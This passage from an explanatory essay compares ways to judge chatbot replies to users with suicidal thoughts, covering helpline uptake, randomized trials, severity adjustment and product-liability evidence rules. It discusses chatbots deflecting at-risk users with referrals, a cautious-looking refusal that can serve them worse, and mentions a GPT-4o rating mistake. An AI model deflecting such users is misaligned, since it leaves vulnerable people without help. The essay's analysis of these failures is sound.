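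The evidence that people often ignore referrals is better. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3,800 people a month complete a self-test on the Dutch suicide helpline's website. About 70 percent score high for suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10 percent go on to the page about contacting the helpline. The researchers therefore ran a randomized trial of a short intervention meant to address what stops people from making contact. Chatbots seldom try to address these barriers. In the study by Nepal and colleagues, chatbots asked what was stopping the user from seeking outside help in only 2 percent of the replies recommending it.

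### Comparing the remedies

**Randomized safeguard tests** account for severity most reliably, because random assignment balances severe and mild cases between the groups. In the example, the expected rates would be 4.5 percent with support and 6 percent with deflection, and a trial would need about 3,500 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A trial is ethical only while experts are unsure which reply is better.

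**Severity adjustment** uses existing records and compares severe cases with severe cases and mild with mild. With perfect information, it gives the same rates of 4.5 percent for support and 6 percent for deflection. If software sorts each kind of case correctly only 90 percent of the time, the adjusted rates become 5.5 percent for support and 4.9 percent for deflection, so the developer would still choose the worse reply. At 95 percent accuracy, the rate for support is correctly lower, but only slightly, at 5.1 percent compared with 5.4 percent for deflection. Current software may be far less accurate than that, since the attempt to identify depressive symptoms from ChatGPT histories did little better than guessing.

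Severity matters for reply labels too. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends reporting results separately for more and less severe cases. It also recommends counting unnecessary refusals as failures alongside harmful replies, so a chatbot couldn't get a perfect score by deflecting everyone.

**Delayed outcome measures** guard against a repeat of the GPT-4o mistake. A developer could ask consenting users how they are a week or a month later, instead of relying on an instant rating. But the delay doesn't remove confounding, and people who are doing badly may be the least likely to answer. These measures are most useful as outcomes in a randomized test.

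**Separate standards for fixing and blaming** would let a developer act on a suspicion before settling who is at fault. A one-third probability of causation would not win Dana's case, but it is ample reason to replace the 12 replies if the replacements are likely to be at least as good for similar users. The condition is needed because deflecting those users may look like a cautious fix even when it serves them worse.

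US evidence law partly supports this separation. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally prevents a plaintiff from using a later safety improvement to prove that a product was defective. California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's narrower rule does not apply to strict product liability claims, so Dana's lawyers could show a jury the update that removed the replies. Extending California's rule to those claims would remove one reason for companies to delay a fix.
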